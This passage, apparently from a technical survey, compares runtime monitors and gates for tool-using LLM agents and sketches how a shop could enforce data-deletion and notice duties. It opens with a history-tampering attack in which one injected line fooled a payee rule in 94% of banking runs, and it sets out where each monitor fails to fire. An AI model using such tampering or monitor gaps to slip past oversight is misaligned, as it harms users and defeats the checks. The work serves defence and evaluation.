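An attacker can also tamper with the history. Adding one line that looked like account data made the payee rule accept the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Restricting the rule to results from the agent's own lookups reduced this to zero, with no loss of detection.

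The researchers could not test rules with time windows on these recordings because neither AgentDojo nor STAC includes timestamps, so they wrote their own logs to test three such rules. One rule allows an export only if the consent is at most 24 hours old. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These results show that MonPoly can apply a time window, but they don't measure how often real agents would violate one.

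The study calls its rules "obligations", but each requires something to have happened earlier, so they are provisions in Hilty and colleagues' terms. None requires a later step, such as deletion.

### When blocking raises task success

One might expect a gate to make an agent safer but less useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found a case where it did the opposite. They put four gates around an agent in the airline part of tau2-bench. The gates have no rule language. Each is a short program that checks the proposed call against the current database, for example

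```
if the call changes the number of passengers in a booking:
    reject it and give the reason
```

The agent, gpt-4o-mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat run with 15 new attempts per task gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

The gain comes from blocking calls that the airline's tools would otherwise carry out, since they accept any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error. When a gate blocked a forbidden change, the agent had another chance to finish the task properly. In one task, the simulated customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without gates in at most one of 16.

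With gates, the agent's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. It rose from 46.7% to 51.7% on the other 24, which may be due to chance. Gates did not help in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. The agent completed 37 of 64 attempts there with gates and 40 without, a difference that may also be due to chance.

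The gates also varied in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, 40 of them wrongly. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also developed and tested the gates on the same tasks, and some of the gain may come from the reasons included in the gates' responses to the agent. With gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

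So blocking is most likely to help when the tool would accept a forbidden change, the database shows that it is forbidden, and the agent can find another way to do the task. If a gate crashes, the call goes through by design, which would be risky for a privacy rule such as A.

### What each monitor can do

| Monitor | What its rules can use | Response | Can it add a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The run so far, if the developer programs the check | Ask the user, stop, reconsider, or make a preset call | Yes, after a trigger |
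| Agent-C | The order of tool calls; the database | Have the model generate another call | No |
| Mission shield | History with time windows; places; text | Block | No |
| TRAC | The order of labelled events | Resample, remind, or switch model | No |
| Reddy and colleagues' gates | The proposed call; the database; which records the agent has read | Block and give a reason | No |
| MonPoly, offline | History with time windows | Report | No |

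"Mission shield" is the monitor for evacuation planning. TRAC can replace the agent's next step with one from another model, but that model still has to choose the correct call.

The shop could use AgentSpec, Agent-C or the mission shield to enforce F-before by blocking the sharing until Alice has received a notice. A gate like Reddy and colleagues' would also work if the database stores the notices. The systems differ more on D and on the version of F that allows the notice to come after the sharing.

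### A notice after the sharing

AgentSpec is the only one of the six that could ensure this notice. The shop would write something like

```
rule @notify_after_sharing
trigger agent_finish
check shared_without_notice
enforce invoke_action(notify_user)
end
```

and program `shared_without_notice` to search the run for a sharing with no notice after it. (A real rule would also pass on the names of the customer and the vendor.) When the agent finishes its task, the monitor sends the missing notice. If the agent crashes or never finishes, the trigger never occurs. Wang and colleagues did not test a rule like this, and their paper does not settle what happens if the notification fails.

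Agent-C could only report that the notice was missing, by ending the session with an error. TRAC would not report a violation, although someone reading the remaining formula could see that a notice was outstanding. Reddy and colleagues' gates would do nothing, because they react only to calls the agent proposes. MonPoly could report a notice that was more than three days late if the log contained times.

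The mission shield is harder to classify. Its logs include times, so at the next event it could detect that a notice was still missing for data shared three days earlier. But its published response is to refuse the current call, which may be unrelated to the notice, and the paper does not describe a separate alert for missed duties.

### A deletion within 30 days

As documented, none of the six systems could ensure D and still let the shop use the 30 days. Alice makes her request on day 4 and her chat ends, so on day 34 there may be no agent working on anything that concerns her.

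AgentSpec could delete her record at the end of the chat on day 4, which satisfies D but gives up the remaining time the record could be kept. A later deletion would need a trigger on day 34. AgentSpec allows custom triggers, and its rules for self-driving cars can respond to events such as the start of rain, so a "deadline reached" event seems possible. But the version for tool-using agents is built into the agent's loop of planning and acting, and it is unclear from the paper whether a rule could take effect while no agent is running.

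Agent-C would first need a tool call that records the deletion request, because its rules refer only to tool calls. It would then report an error when the chat ended on day 4, with 30 days still to go. Its `After` rules have no time limits, so the shop could not configure it to wait.

TRAC could keep the deletion in its remaining formula but not its due date. The mission shield might detect a missed deadline at the next event, with the same uncertainty as for F. The gates would not delete the record or report the failure. MonPoly could report a missed deletion from a timestamped log, much as Arfelt and colleagues' monitor found the grant applications that the Danish foundation had never deleted.

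### What the shop would have to add

The shop could keep any of the blocking monitors for A, B and C, and add a second component for duties. Like any monitor that deletes records itself, this component needs a clock, a store of open duties and a tool it can call without the agent.

The clock could be a scheduled job that runs every day, whether or not anyone is chatting with the agent. TRAC's remaining formula comes closest to the store, but the store would also have to include the customer, the due date and any failed attempts. AgentSpec's `invoke_action` is a good starting point for the tool, but the call would have to work outside the agent's run. Put together, the component for D might look like this:

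```
when a verified request for customer c arrives:
    store (delete c, due in 30 days)
when the database confirms the deletion:
    remove the entry
once a day:
    for every entry due within 5 days:
        call delete_record(c)
        if the call fails, keep the entry and alert staff
```

For F, sharing data would create an entry for a notice due in three days, with a shorter margin. WhyEnf already provides the timing logic, so the shop would not have to write it, but someone would have to connect WhyEnf to the agent's tools.

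The new component also has to work with the gates. For example, the mission shield's retention rule would block the monitor from deleting Alice's last record unless someone had authorised the deletion. The shop could treat a verified deletion request as authorisation, except while a court order is in force.

Testing the result would require a new kind of benchmark. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the session and any approval. For D, the test would also have to continue after the chat ends. It could move a simulated clock forward by 30 days, make the deletion tool fail on some of those days, and then check whether Alice's record is still in the database.
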